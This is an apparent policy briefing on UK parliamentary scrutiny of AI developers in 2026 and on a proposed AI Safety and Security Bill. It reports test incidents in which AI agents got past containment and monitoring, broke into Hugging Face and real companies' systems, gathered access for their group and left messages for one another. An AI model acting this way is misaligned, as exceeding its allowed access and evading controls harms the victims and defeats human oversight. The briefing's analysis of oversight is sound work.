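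### Warnings from inside the companies

On 9 September Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on social media that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on course to find one. Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and described the race to build self-improving superintelligence as "gambling with our lives", according to LBC.

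Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, and the summer's incidents neither confirm nor refute it. It mattered politically because it came from someone who knew the technology well and still worked for a leading developer. Some dismissed such warnings as publicity ahead of the companies' stock market listings. Darren Jones, a former Labour minister, mentioned that suspicion when he called for an international treaty, but argued that governments had to step in either way.

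Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to a December Axios report, "AI leaders beg". In a November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei suggested that a developer might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He did not want a general pause.

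Some companies slowed down a little. On 26 August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. On 30 November Amodei announced a six-week delay to the next stage of Anthropic's latest model, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But the companies decided how long to wait, and each had a commercial reason not to wait longer than its rivals. President Trump, whose government has the most power over them, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

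### The government's account of the incidents

Narayan's written statement of 7 September was the government's fullest response. The minister told MPs that the security measures already recommended by the government's National Cyber Security Centre, combined with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. Narayan also said that AI could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security if its abilities advanced faster than the techniques for controlling it.

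These two positions are compatible, since an accident can be both preventable and a sign of worse to come. It is easy to accept that the Anthropic and Meta incidents were preventable, because a proper check would have found the open internet connection. Tighter limits on internet access would also have stopped most of what happened at AISI. The claim is weaker for OpenAI, whose agents got through barriers that the company had tested, so the minister's argument there depends on monitoring. OpenAI estimated that the monitors it was using by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But when a simpler alert went off in June, staff let the test continue.

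The statement also did not explain why none of these organisations had followed existing good practice, if doing so would have prevented the incidents. AISI described its own settings as common practice in the field. Making good practice compulsory would be an obvious response, but Narayan proposed no new legal duties for AI developers. The statement instead pointed to £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and to a review of whether cyber security guidance should cover autonomous AI in more detail. AISI would tighten its own controls.

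Most of the other measures would help potential victims defend themselves. But Narayan also told MPs that the affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. Anthropic had described the weaknesses its models exploited as basic, so either those standards are low or meeting them gives little protection.

### Had voluntary safeguards failed?

Onwurah had already raised the question of legislation in a letter of 4 September, which the House of Commons published. She asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident, and what companies had to report when similar incidents happened. Many MPs concluded that voluntary safeguards had failed. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September, and Mondaq (2026) links its timing to the incidents.

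The MPs were right that developors had decided for themselves how to contain and monitor their tests, and had done it badly. But the agreements of November 2023 were mainly about giving governments access to new models before release, and the incidents did not breach them. A law that only made those agreements binding would probably not have prevented the incidents, because they all happened during testing and OpenAI's main model was never going to be released. To prevent a repeat, Parliament would have to regulate how companies handle models that are still inside their laboratories, which may be entirely in the United States.

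The case for a duty to report is stronger. Anthropic searched for incidents and published what it found, but Meta confirmed its incident only after a press report. According to the software developer Willison (2026), Google had known since July that its Gemini model had broken into real companies' systems during tests, but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google's explanation was that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it found that the company was real. Even if that is true, regulators and other developers could not learn from incidents they had not heard about.

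The incidents are weaker evidence about how AI behaves in ordinary use. Lowenstein pointed out that none of them occurred in normal commercial service, and warned that treating them as one problem would lead to the wrong remedies. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the ExploitGym test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software. The incidents also did not involve criminals using AI, unlike the November attack that disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, according to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

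It is less clear what these incidents show about loss of control. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI thought its agents were trying to complete the task they had been given. But at OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group. OpenAI concluded that loss-of-control incidents were now possible. This is a reason to take the possibility of AI permanently escaping human control seriously before models become more capable, though it does not show that such an escape is likely.

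### The model that AISI had not tested

The government's confidence in AISI also came under pressure that September. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that the company had withheld it from AISI while letting similar American organisations test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing of a model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried that American companies were becoming more protectionist.

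Davey raised this report at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September, the day of Hubinger's post. Burnham told him that he was "absolutely right" about the risks to national security, and said that giving Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table had improved the government's discussion of AI. But the Prime Minister did not announce any steps to obtain the model.

In a fuller reply to journalists, the Cabinet Office described AISI as the best-funded institute of its kind in the world, said that it still worked closely with Anthropic, and cited its recent test of GPT-6 Astra. None of this contradicted the report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI's director explained to Byrne that Mythos 5.1 was restricted to American organisations. This suggests that Anthropic had not singled AISI out, but it also meant that Britain had been unable to test the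 successor to Mythos 5, which had taken most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's own tests.

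## How have MPs questioned the developers, and what did they learn?

Mythos 5.1 reached users before AISI had tested it, as at least one earlier frontier model had. A Commons committee complained about the same problem in May 2024, six months after the leading developers agreed to let governments test their models. Since then, MPs and peers have pressed the companies in letters and hearings. In October 2026, one committee questioned four developers together, right after hearing from people who had resigned from two of those companies.

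### The testing agreement of 2023

From late 2022 until May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chaired by the Conservative Greg Clark, ran an inquiry into how Britain should govern AI. On 8 November 2023 it questioned Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the Bletchley Park summit. Six days earlier, the developers had promised to let governments test new models. Clifford explained what the promise covered and why ministers had wanted it.

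Clifford gave the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished in the summer of 2022 and then tested for six months, mainly with its own staff. He thought this was responsible but saw two reasons not to rely on such testing in future. Private companies do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. OpenAI could also take its time because it had no serious competitor. He expected companies with rivals to face great commercial pressure to release early, since customers could not use a product while it was being tested.

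The nine developers had therefore agreed to tests for the most extreme risks, carried out with the governments of the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia.

Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP, asked whether a model might learn from the government's tests and so give an attacker an advantage. Clifford replied that AISI would have "logging-free access", so developers would not use its inputs in later versions. The tests should also match how the public would get the model. If a company offered it only as a chatbot, testing the chatbot could be enough, but if customers could retrain it or download the whole model, AISI would have to test it in that form too.

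Aaron Bell, another Conservative, asked what it meant for the world if China was not part of the testing agreement. Clifford answered that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and western ones did not serve customers in China. That answer is now out of date, because anyone in Britain can download leading Chinese open-weight models. Clifford did identify open publication as one of the hardest questions at the summit. He also confirmed to Greg Clark that unacceptable bias counted as a safety risk. AISI stopped working on bias in 2025.

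Clifford's point about commercial pressure was a reason to doubt the agreement. A company that might cut short its own tests to beat a rival might also skip the government's tests, and the agreement carried no penalty for this.

Later that month, Baroness Stowell, the Conservative chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, asked Rob Sherman of Meta and Owen Larter, then of Microsoft, whether their companies could recall a model that proved unsafe. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee*, Sherman talked about precautions before release and the responsibilities of businesses that use a model. Larter did not answer the question, though the session was short of time. Meta could not have recalled its Llama models, which it was already publishing for anyone to download. Both men appeared before MPs in October 2026, by which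 time Larter worked for Google DeepMind.

### The models that AISI could not get

In spring 2024, months after the agreement, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having given AISI access, and that Anthropic had already done this in March. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American safety institute. In 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to let American officials test new models first.

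According to Rowe in *MPs on AI*, the science committee's final report found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for the pre-release tests that were supposed to be a focus of its work. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused.

This was a good recommendation for a voluntary system. A promise with no legal force works mainly through reputation, and a company's reputation does not suffer if nobody knows it broke the promise. Ministers could also have acted on the recommendation without an Act of Parliament. But the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the report on 28 May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved for the general election. The committee then ceased to exist, so its members could not pursue the finding.

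Labour ministers have since declined to give this kind of information. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had let AISI test its Gemini 3 model before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied in a written answer on 14 January that the government did not give a running commentary on models being tested. Companies might well share less with AISI if ministers discussed each model in public, but the policy meant that MPs could not tell whether developers were keeping their promises. MPs learned about Mythos 5.1 from the press.

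### The letter to Google DeepMind

In 2025 parliamentarians could cite a more public promise. Google and other developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to be open about how they assessed the risks of their models and what part outsiders, such as governments, played in those assessments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later.

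At the end of August, 60 MPs and peers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter. The signatories asked the company to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, to name the government bodies and other outsiders that tested each model and say when they tested it, and to treat a model as "deployed" once the public could use it.

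The dispute was largely about that definition. Google had called the March release experimental and said the documentation would come with the full release. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that campaigners saw this new way of releasing models as a means to escape the commitments. Google denied any breach and said AISI had been among the testers of Gemini 2.5.

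The signatories were right about the definition. A person who asks a model for help with a cyber attack gets the same answer whether or not the company calls the model experimental, so the public needs the safety information when access begins. But Google's delay in publishing it did not show that the model was unsafe or that the company had failed to test it.

Google could also answer in a short press statement, because an open letter gives its signatories no chance to ask follow-up questions. Google DeepMind gave AISI early access to Gemini 3 that autumn, which was an improvement, although there is no evidence that the letter caused it. Hersey thought the developers cooperated with testers partly to prevent strict British and American rules. If so, they might cooperate less without the prospect of legislation.

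### Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

In a letter dated 4 September 2026, which the House of Commons published, Onwurah asked Narayan about the summer's incidents. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough, what ministers had discussed with developers about stopping AI systems from bypassing safety controls, and how confident the government was in the tests developers ran before release.

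The rest of her letter was about Clifford. Since the 2023 hearing he had written the AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised Starmer on AI. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious scientific research, much of it involving AI. At the start of September he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and how it would stop commercially valuable information from ARIA's projects reaching Anthropic.

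Anthropic's answer to the conflict was that Clifford would recuse himself from ARIA business involving the company. Recusal works well when a conflict comes up occasionally, but less well for the chair of a body that funds a great deal of AI research, because projects with no connection to Anthropic could still produce results useful to it. Onwurah asked Narayan whether he thought any conflict was too large for recusal to solve.

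Clifford had resigned from ARIA by 7 September. That day Byrne wrote to Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, about the resignation (Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). Anthropic had told the media that it had an arrangement with Reynolds's department, and Byrne asked for the details. He also asked whether ministers would publish the advice behind the decision and review their rules on moves between senior public posts and large technology companies. He complained that the department had not told his committee, which is responsible for scrutinising it, about the resignation.

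The two chairs were not solely responsible for Clifford's departure, since The Guardian had been covering the appointment from 2 September. But their letters shifted attention from Clifford's choice to the officials who had approved it. The case also raised a difficulty for Parliament, because MPs depend for explanations on the few people in Britain who understand both the government's AI policy and the developers' technology. In 2023 Clifford had explained to MPs why the state should not leave testing to the companies, and three years later he was joining one of them to influence governments.

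Byrne also had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. In a second letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and had heard nothing definite until that week. AISI then offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne wrote that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament. AISI is a government body, so Parliament's limited power over foreign companies does not explain the delay.

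### The hearing of 13 October 2026

On 22 September the Business Committee published letters inviting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to give evidence three weeks later. It also invited AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed some of the questions that the companies might face:

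- whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent safety testing, or whether the law should require testing before release
- whether they would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by a model, models copying themselves without permission, and signs that human control was failing
- what would prevent competition between companies or countries from lowering safety standards, and which international requirements should be compulsory

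Byrne told the companies that trust was the main issue his committee had found in its work on AI. According to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*, he gave them until 29 September to say whether they would attend and asked for written answers before the hearing.

Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on the day the committee published its letters. Kelly reported that a senior American official justified keeping new models from AISI by saying "they're American companies". The official said the government had the same policy for every new frontier model.

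The day before the hearing, Narayan announced AISI's renewed access and said that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on another country's technology, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The voluntary system had just recovered when the companies faced MPs, which made it easier for them to defend, but the minister had admitted that the recovery might not last.

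#### The former employees

The committee first heard from four former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence directly to the companies.

The witnesses criticised the industry's safety culture and explained why colleagues who shared their worries might keep quiet. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, they described commercial pressure, restrictive employment contracts and the money staff could lose by speaking out. The best-known example is OpenAI, which until 2024 asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Their shares in the company could depend on signing.

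Former employees may have grievances, and people who leave over safety are likely to be more worried than those who stay. Their judgement that a company is reckless is therefore only one view from inside it. Their evidence about contracts and pay is easier to rely on, because MPs can check it against documents. It also shows why outsiders might hear little about a problem even if many employees know of it. AISI can look for dangerous abilities in a finished model, but it depends on staff to find out whether a company rushed a test or ignored a warning.

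#### The companies

The four companies disagreed openly about whether the law should bind them, and Anthropic went furthest in saying it should. Its witness, Lord Booth-Smith, is its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and was Sunak's chief of staff when the government decided not to legislate. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), he told MPs that AI safety rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough.

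Tom Duff Gordon, who holds the equivalent post at OpenAI, was more cautious. He said some elements should be compulsory, starting with incident reporting, and supported both a legal framework and an international convention. He thought voluntary commitments were not a good long-term plan for managing the risks of the most advanced models.

OpenAI had already called for mandatory safety requirements in a policy paper in September, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, so this was not a concession that MPs had won at the hearing. In the paper, OpenAI supported independent assessments and rules on when development should slow down or stop, and argued that the law should focus on the largest developers. TechRadar noted that OpenAI had an interest in such rules, since costly requirements favour rich companies over smaller rivals, but a law limited to the largest developers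 would not impose those costs on small companies.

Google and Meta are at least as rich, so self-interest does not explain why the other two witnesses held back. When MPs asked Owen Larter directly whether Google DeepMind supported a binding legal framework, he replied that its priority was to work on standards. Some laws would have to wait for technical standards, because a duty to test a model means little until people agree what a good test is. But Larter did not say whether the standards should be binding, which a company can do while it works on them.

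Sherman, for Meta, praised Britain for already having regulators for particular sectors, so that it did not have to start from nothing. He had said much the same in February to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that he described the British strategy as in some respects "a global model" and called AISI a leader in its field. He also said that Meta did not build separate models for different countries. A British requirement to change a model would therefore affect Meta's product everywhere, or give Meta a reason not to offer it in Britain. That is a stronger argument for international rules than for relying on sector regulators, which do not examine frontier models before release.

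MPs also asked what the companies would do if AISI or one of Britain's intelligence agencies (MI5, MI6 or GCHQ) told them that a model was dangerous. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported that Duff Gordon promised to check such a warning immediately and treat it as a top priority. OpenAI could stop training or deploying a model it controlled, or decide not to release it. Booth-Smith said that Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency gave it convincing evidence.

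Both men added that other companies also host these models on their own computers. Duff Gordon acknowledged that OpenAI did not always control a model in that case, so the companies could not promise that they could always switch a model off. Anthropic's promise also left the company to judge whether the evidence was convincing, and an intelligence agency might be unable to share its best evidence with a foreign business.

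Press accounts of the hearing focused on binding rules and on withdrawing dangerous models. For the other questions, the table also uses what the companies had said or done elsewhere.

| Company | Binding rules | Independent testing | Incident reporting | Withdrawing a model that the authorities consider dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some rules should be compulsory | Supported independent assessments in its September policy paper | Should be among the first legal duties | Would investigate at once; could stop training, deployment or release of models it controlled |
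| Anthropic | Rules should be compulsory | Lets AISI test models by agreement, but not Mythos 5.1 before release; its chief executive backed outside testing in November | Searched for and disclosed its own incidents in July | Would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing, where it had control |
| Google DeepMind | Did not endorse them; preferred to work on standards | Lets AISI test models by agreement, including Gemini 4 Argon | Disclosed its incidents in September after a newspaper asked | No commitment reported |
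| Meta | Did not endorse them; praised existing regulators | Praised AISI's work in February | Confirmed its incident in August after a press report | No commitment reported; avoided a similar question from peers in 2023 |

Duff Gordon told MPs that OpenAI had abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and he offered this as proof that the company took safety seriously. According to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, he said the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment".

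The cancelled release was fair evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons. But OpenAI had set the standard, run the assessment and made the decision itself, and MPs heard only its account. Another developer might have released a model with the same results. The Hugging Face incident had also shown that cancelling a release does not remove every danger.

Booth-Smith told the committee that Anthropic had safeguards in place and believed the models it had released were safe, but was still learning how people used them. He said the most immediate risk was in cyber security, where its Mythos model was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities each month. Defenders can repair these, but attackers can use them if they find them first. He also thought AI could cause real harm by helping people to make biological or chemical weapons.

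MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, gave a similar warning on the same day in his annual speech on threats to Britain. He said such misuse had not yet happened, but he gave more weight to AI's potential to transform biological weapons than to other possible misuses.

#### AISI and the Cabinet Office

The officials who appeared last gave the clearest answers of the day. De Zoete told MPs that AISI did not certify, approve or reject models. He acknowledged that it could not stop a company from releasing a model, even one it thought dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for now.

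AISI has good reasons not to certify models. Its tests can find dangerous abilities but cannot prove that none exist, and a company could use a certificate to reassure customers or defend itself in court. Developers may also be more open with an institute that cannot punish them. But no other public body in Britain has the job of refusing a release. De Zoete's answer therefore left MPs with the question of who should have that power. The committee took up this question in its November report.

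Byrne told Wired that McCallum's warning and Little's admission on the same day "tells you everything you need to know". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) quoted him as saying the companies were in "disarray" over the rules. He added that officials had admitted the government had not yet decided how or when to act.

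### How much could the committee compel?

All four companies accepted the committee's invitation, so its weak powers over witnesses abroad did not matter this time. The witnesses from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked on policy, as did Sherman when he gave evidence for Meta in February. They could state their companies' positions with authority, but engineers could have better explained why nobody had monitored the summer's tests. The committee did not write to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer, so it learned nothing about their positions.

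New York City Council had used stronger powers in a similar hearing on 5 October. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to attend only after the council threatened them with subpoenas (legal orders to appear). Representatives of all three companies and Meta testified under oath. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, head of its Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities. SpaceXAI received a subpoena but did not attend.

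Legal compulsion did not make the companies' answers much better. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, grew frustrated when they did not say directly who would be legally liable if an AI model caused deaths or serious financial harm. She concluded that none of the four could put a number on the risk of a catastrophe. That was probably partly due to honest uncertainty, which a legal order cannot remove.

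Select committees can also take evidence under oath, though they rarely do. An oath would add most when witnesses are asked about facts they know, such as the date a company discovered an incident, and little when they are asked whether a company would obey a future law. Documents might be more useful still. For example, with the results that led OpenAI to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra, AISI or another expert could have told MPs whether the decision was cautious or obvious. A committee can ask for such papers, but it would struggle to make a company hand over those it holds in California.

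British courts cannot hold a person liable for evidence given to a select committee, which protects former employees of AI developers who testify against claims for defamation or breach of contract in Britain. An American company could still try to sue them in an American court.

### What the companies did not settle

The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different thresholds for what is unsafe, and each judges its own models. The public therefore learns little from such a promise unless the company also publishes its threshold and lets someone else check the result. The committee had raised this in September, when it asked whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needed independent testing. OpenAI had accepted the principle of outside assessment, and in November Amodei supported including it in American law. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic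 had accepted that AISI or a British regulator should be able to block a release.

MPs also did not get the same commitment on reporting from every company. OpenAI's support for a legal duty was useful because companies disclose different things without one. The hearing did not settle how soon a company would have to report, whether it would have to report near misses, or which government would receive the reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, and the White House's request about testing suggests that it would want the reports first.

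Byrne told Wired that he had meant the hearing to expose the differences between some of the world's richest companies and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. A chair with that aim is likely to ask for yes or no answers, and a witness who says "standards" then looks evasive even if they have a reasonable argument. But Larter and Sherman had the chance to make that argument, and the officials' admissions did not depend on how Byrne framed the questions.

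### After the hearing

The hearing mainly affected the committee's own work. On 14 October the committee announced that it would keep its inquiry open indefinitely, publish short reports on particular issues, track the commitments that ministers and companies had made, and return to questions they had left unanswered. It also planned to compare the evidence with the protections proposed in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The hearing created no new legal duties for the companies and gave AISI no new powers over them.

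The Business Committee used the testimony in its report of 18 November, which called for an AI Safety and Security Bill. The evidence that evaluators had no guaranteed access, and that nobody in government could stop a release, gave the committee a more specific case for legislation than the science committee had in 2024. The Business Committee also has more time to pursue the matter, because the next general election need not be held until 2029. Ministers are due to reply by mid-January 2027.

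## What would the Business Committee's AI Safety and Security Bill require?

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business Committee called for a law that would require developers of the riskiest AI systems to back up their safety claims, and would create a regulator that could stop them from training or releasing a model. The committee did not draft the bill, so ministers would have to work out many of the details. It asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session, which is unlikely to begin before late 2027, so the new powers would probably not be available until 2028 even if the government supported them.

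The main argument of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reflected in the title, is that Britain will get the benefits of AI only if people and businesses trust it enough to use it. Using estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the committee calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Those figures are the top of the range, and the OECD's lowest estimate of productivity growth is less than a third of its highest. The committee also thinks Britain could export "AI assurance", the business of checking that AI systems are safe.

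This argument supports some parts of the plan better than others. A small firm deciding whether to let AI handle its invoices probably cares about errors, customer data and who pays when something goes wrong. A rule on biological weapons is less likely to affect its decision. The case for controlling frontier models rests mainly on the danger they pose, whatever the effect on growth.

### The ten gaps

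#### 1. Harms and risk thresholds

The committee wants ministers to define which harms from frontier AI are unacceptable and how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to hold it back, according to the Society for Computers and Law (SCL). No British law defines these, and the October hearing showed that each company sets its own limits. Most of the committee's other recommendations depend on this one, because a regulator needs set limits to enforce.

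#### 2. Access to models

AISI sees a new model only if the developer agrees. The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release", as Anthropic had shown in September with Mythos 5.1. It wants a statutory power of access, and it wants developers of high-risk systems to give independent evaluators "meaningful" access.

That word could make a large difference. An evaluator with an ordinary customer account can test whether a model refuses a dangerous request. To learn what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals, the evaluator needs a version without safeguards, and enough time and computing power to test it. AISI already gets such versions by agreement.

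#### 3. Independent verification

Under the Business Committee's plan, the regulator could require an independent expert to check a developer's claims about its model, such as a claim that it refuses nearly all requests for help with a cyber attack. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, existing regulators cannot require such checks before a model's release or prevent a release they consider too risky.

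Ministers have not accepted that they need such a power. When an MP asked in April 2026 about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities, Narayan repeated the case for regulating most AI at the point of use. But the MP had asked about the small minority of systems for which regulation at that point may come too late.

The committee's proposed duties would apply to "designated high-risk systems". A developer would need to carry out a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially. This is a sensible addition because developers keep changing models after release, and a model that is safe as a chatbot may not be safe once it can control a computer.

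#### 4. Training, testing and internal use

A British developer can train a powerful model and use it internally without telling the government. The committee wants safeguards to apply during development as well as after release, and the regulator could pause high-risk training and testing.

The summer's incidents are the best evidence for this, because a law that covered only releases would not have applied to the tests. Staff may also give a new model wide access to the company's code and computers long before the public can use it. This is the most intrusive of the ten proposals, because the regulator would need to know about private research in progress. But if people lose control of an AI system, it could well happen at this stage.

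#### 5. Safety evidence before release

The committee wants compulsory safety assessments, with independent scrutiny, before a company deploys a high-risk system. Developers have promised to publish their safety assessments, but no British law requires them to do so or sets a deadline.

Such a duty would apply from the moment of deployment, so the law would have to define that moment. In 2025, Google and 60 parliamentarians disagreed over whether an "experimental" release counted as deployment. The committee's summary refers to the "absence of safety-proof evidence", which suggests a higher standard than any developer can now meet.

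#### 6. Incident reporting

The committee recommended compulsory reporting of AI incidents and near misses, and described reporting arrangements as fragmented. A British organisation that loses personal data in a break-in must normally tell the Information Commissioner within 72 hours, but if an AI agent that had escaped from a test was responsible, nobody has to tell the government how it escaped.

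Experience in California and the EU, which already have reporting rules, suggests that much depends on what counts as an incident. Californian officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

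A British reporting duty that applied only after serious harm would miss most of what happened that summer, because the damage was limited and the incidents were informative for how the models behaved. But if the duty required a separate report on every unsanctioned action, the regulator might receive more than it could read. AISI's agents took such actions in 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge. The regulator could instead ask for immediate reports of actions against real people and regular summaries of the rest.

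#### 7. Power to stop

Neither AISI nor any existing regulator can block a release. The new regulator would be able to delay or prohibit deployment, and to suspend a service already on the market if its risks could not be controlled.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had asked for something similar before the committee reported. While ministers were still expected to produce an AI bill, it wrote that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". It called the voluntary safeguards "imperfect and fragile", according to *Preparing for AI emergencies*, an account of the centre's proposals by the law firm Burges Salmon. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers a general power to make temporary regulations, but only for emergencies that have begun or are about to begin. A regulator would often need to act well before then.

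#### 8. Irreversible release

The committee wants stronger safeguards before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. No British law currently requires the developer to pass any test before publishing them.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was particularly concerned about open-weight models from China, which are cheap and easy to adopt and so could become embedded across the British economy. But open models also let hospitals and universities run AI on their own computers without sending data to an American company, and let researchers examine how the models work. A rule that applied only to the most dangerous models would not affect most of these uses.

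#### 9. Liability and redress

People who suffer harm may not be able to sue the developer, for the reasons the Joint Committee on Human Rights gave in September. The Business Committee wants ministers to create a clear liability regime and specify who is responsible at each point in the supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the business that uses it. It also wants better ways for individuals to get redress.

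Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful without a regulator having to specify how. It works less well for the most serious risks. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so it faces much the same threat from a lawsuit whether a disaster would cost twice its value or a thousand times as much. And if thousands of criminals used several different models to attack British businesses, a victim might never learn which model was involved.

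#### 10. Whistleblowers

British employment law already protects workers who report a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. They can report these to their employer, certain official bodies or an MP, and a contract cannot take this right away.

A researcher at an AI company may still find existing whistleblowing law hard to use. If no law requires a safety test, a company that rushes one has not broken the law, so the researcher would have to show that the rushed test put people in danger. No official body is responsible for acting on the report, either. The committee recommended protected channels for whistleblowers after former employees described the contracts and financial pressures that discourage people from speaking out. The bill's other duties would also help, because a researcher could report a breach of them.

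### Why five approaches?

The committee did not think that rules for developers would be enough. Its summary lists "five distinct but interlocking approaches" that may be necessary:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a digital rights framework that gives people protections and remedies
- criminal offences for using models to cause harm
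- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

Targeted rules are clear, but they cover only dangers that lawmakers have thought of. Few people in 2025 would have written a rule against AI agents leaving messages for one another during a test. A general duty to prevent harm would also cover dangers that lawmakers did not foresee. Britain has regulated workplaces in this way since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people as far as is reasonably practicable. An employer accused of breaking that duty must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

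Companies and courts tend to judge what is reasonable by what others in the industry do, which weakens a general duty. AISI described the settings behind its own incident as common practice. A duty to prevent harm would therefore need detailed guidance from the regulator, or poor practice might pass as reasonable.

Criminal law deals with people who misuse a model, as the new offences on intimate deepfakes do. It does not suit the Hugging Face break-in well, because hacking offences generally require a person who knew what they were doing. Digital rights help people who have lost a loan or a job because of an AI system, but they do not help contain a model under test. The committee wants an international convention because most frontier models come from abroad.

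The list includes almost everything anyone has proposed. The committee recognised that the parts might not fit together by themselves, and asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together.

### Why a regulator separate from AISI?

The committee proposed that a new statutory regulator enforce the rules and that AISI continue to provide technical evidence. AISI has the staff, the equipment and the trust of the developers, but the committee decided against giving it legal powers. It credited AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and to its ability to attract talented people, and wanted to protect both.

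Britain already separates investigation from enforcement in aviation, where the Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why crashes happen and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. AISI's own incident is another reason to separate the two, because the committee wants controls on testing as well as training, and AISI could not credibly investigate itself.

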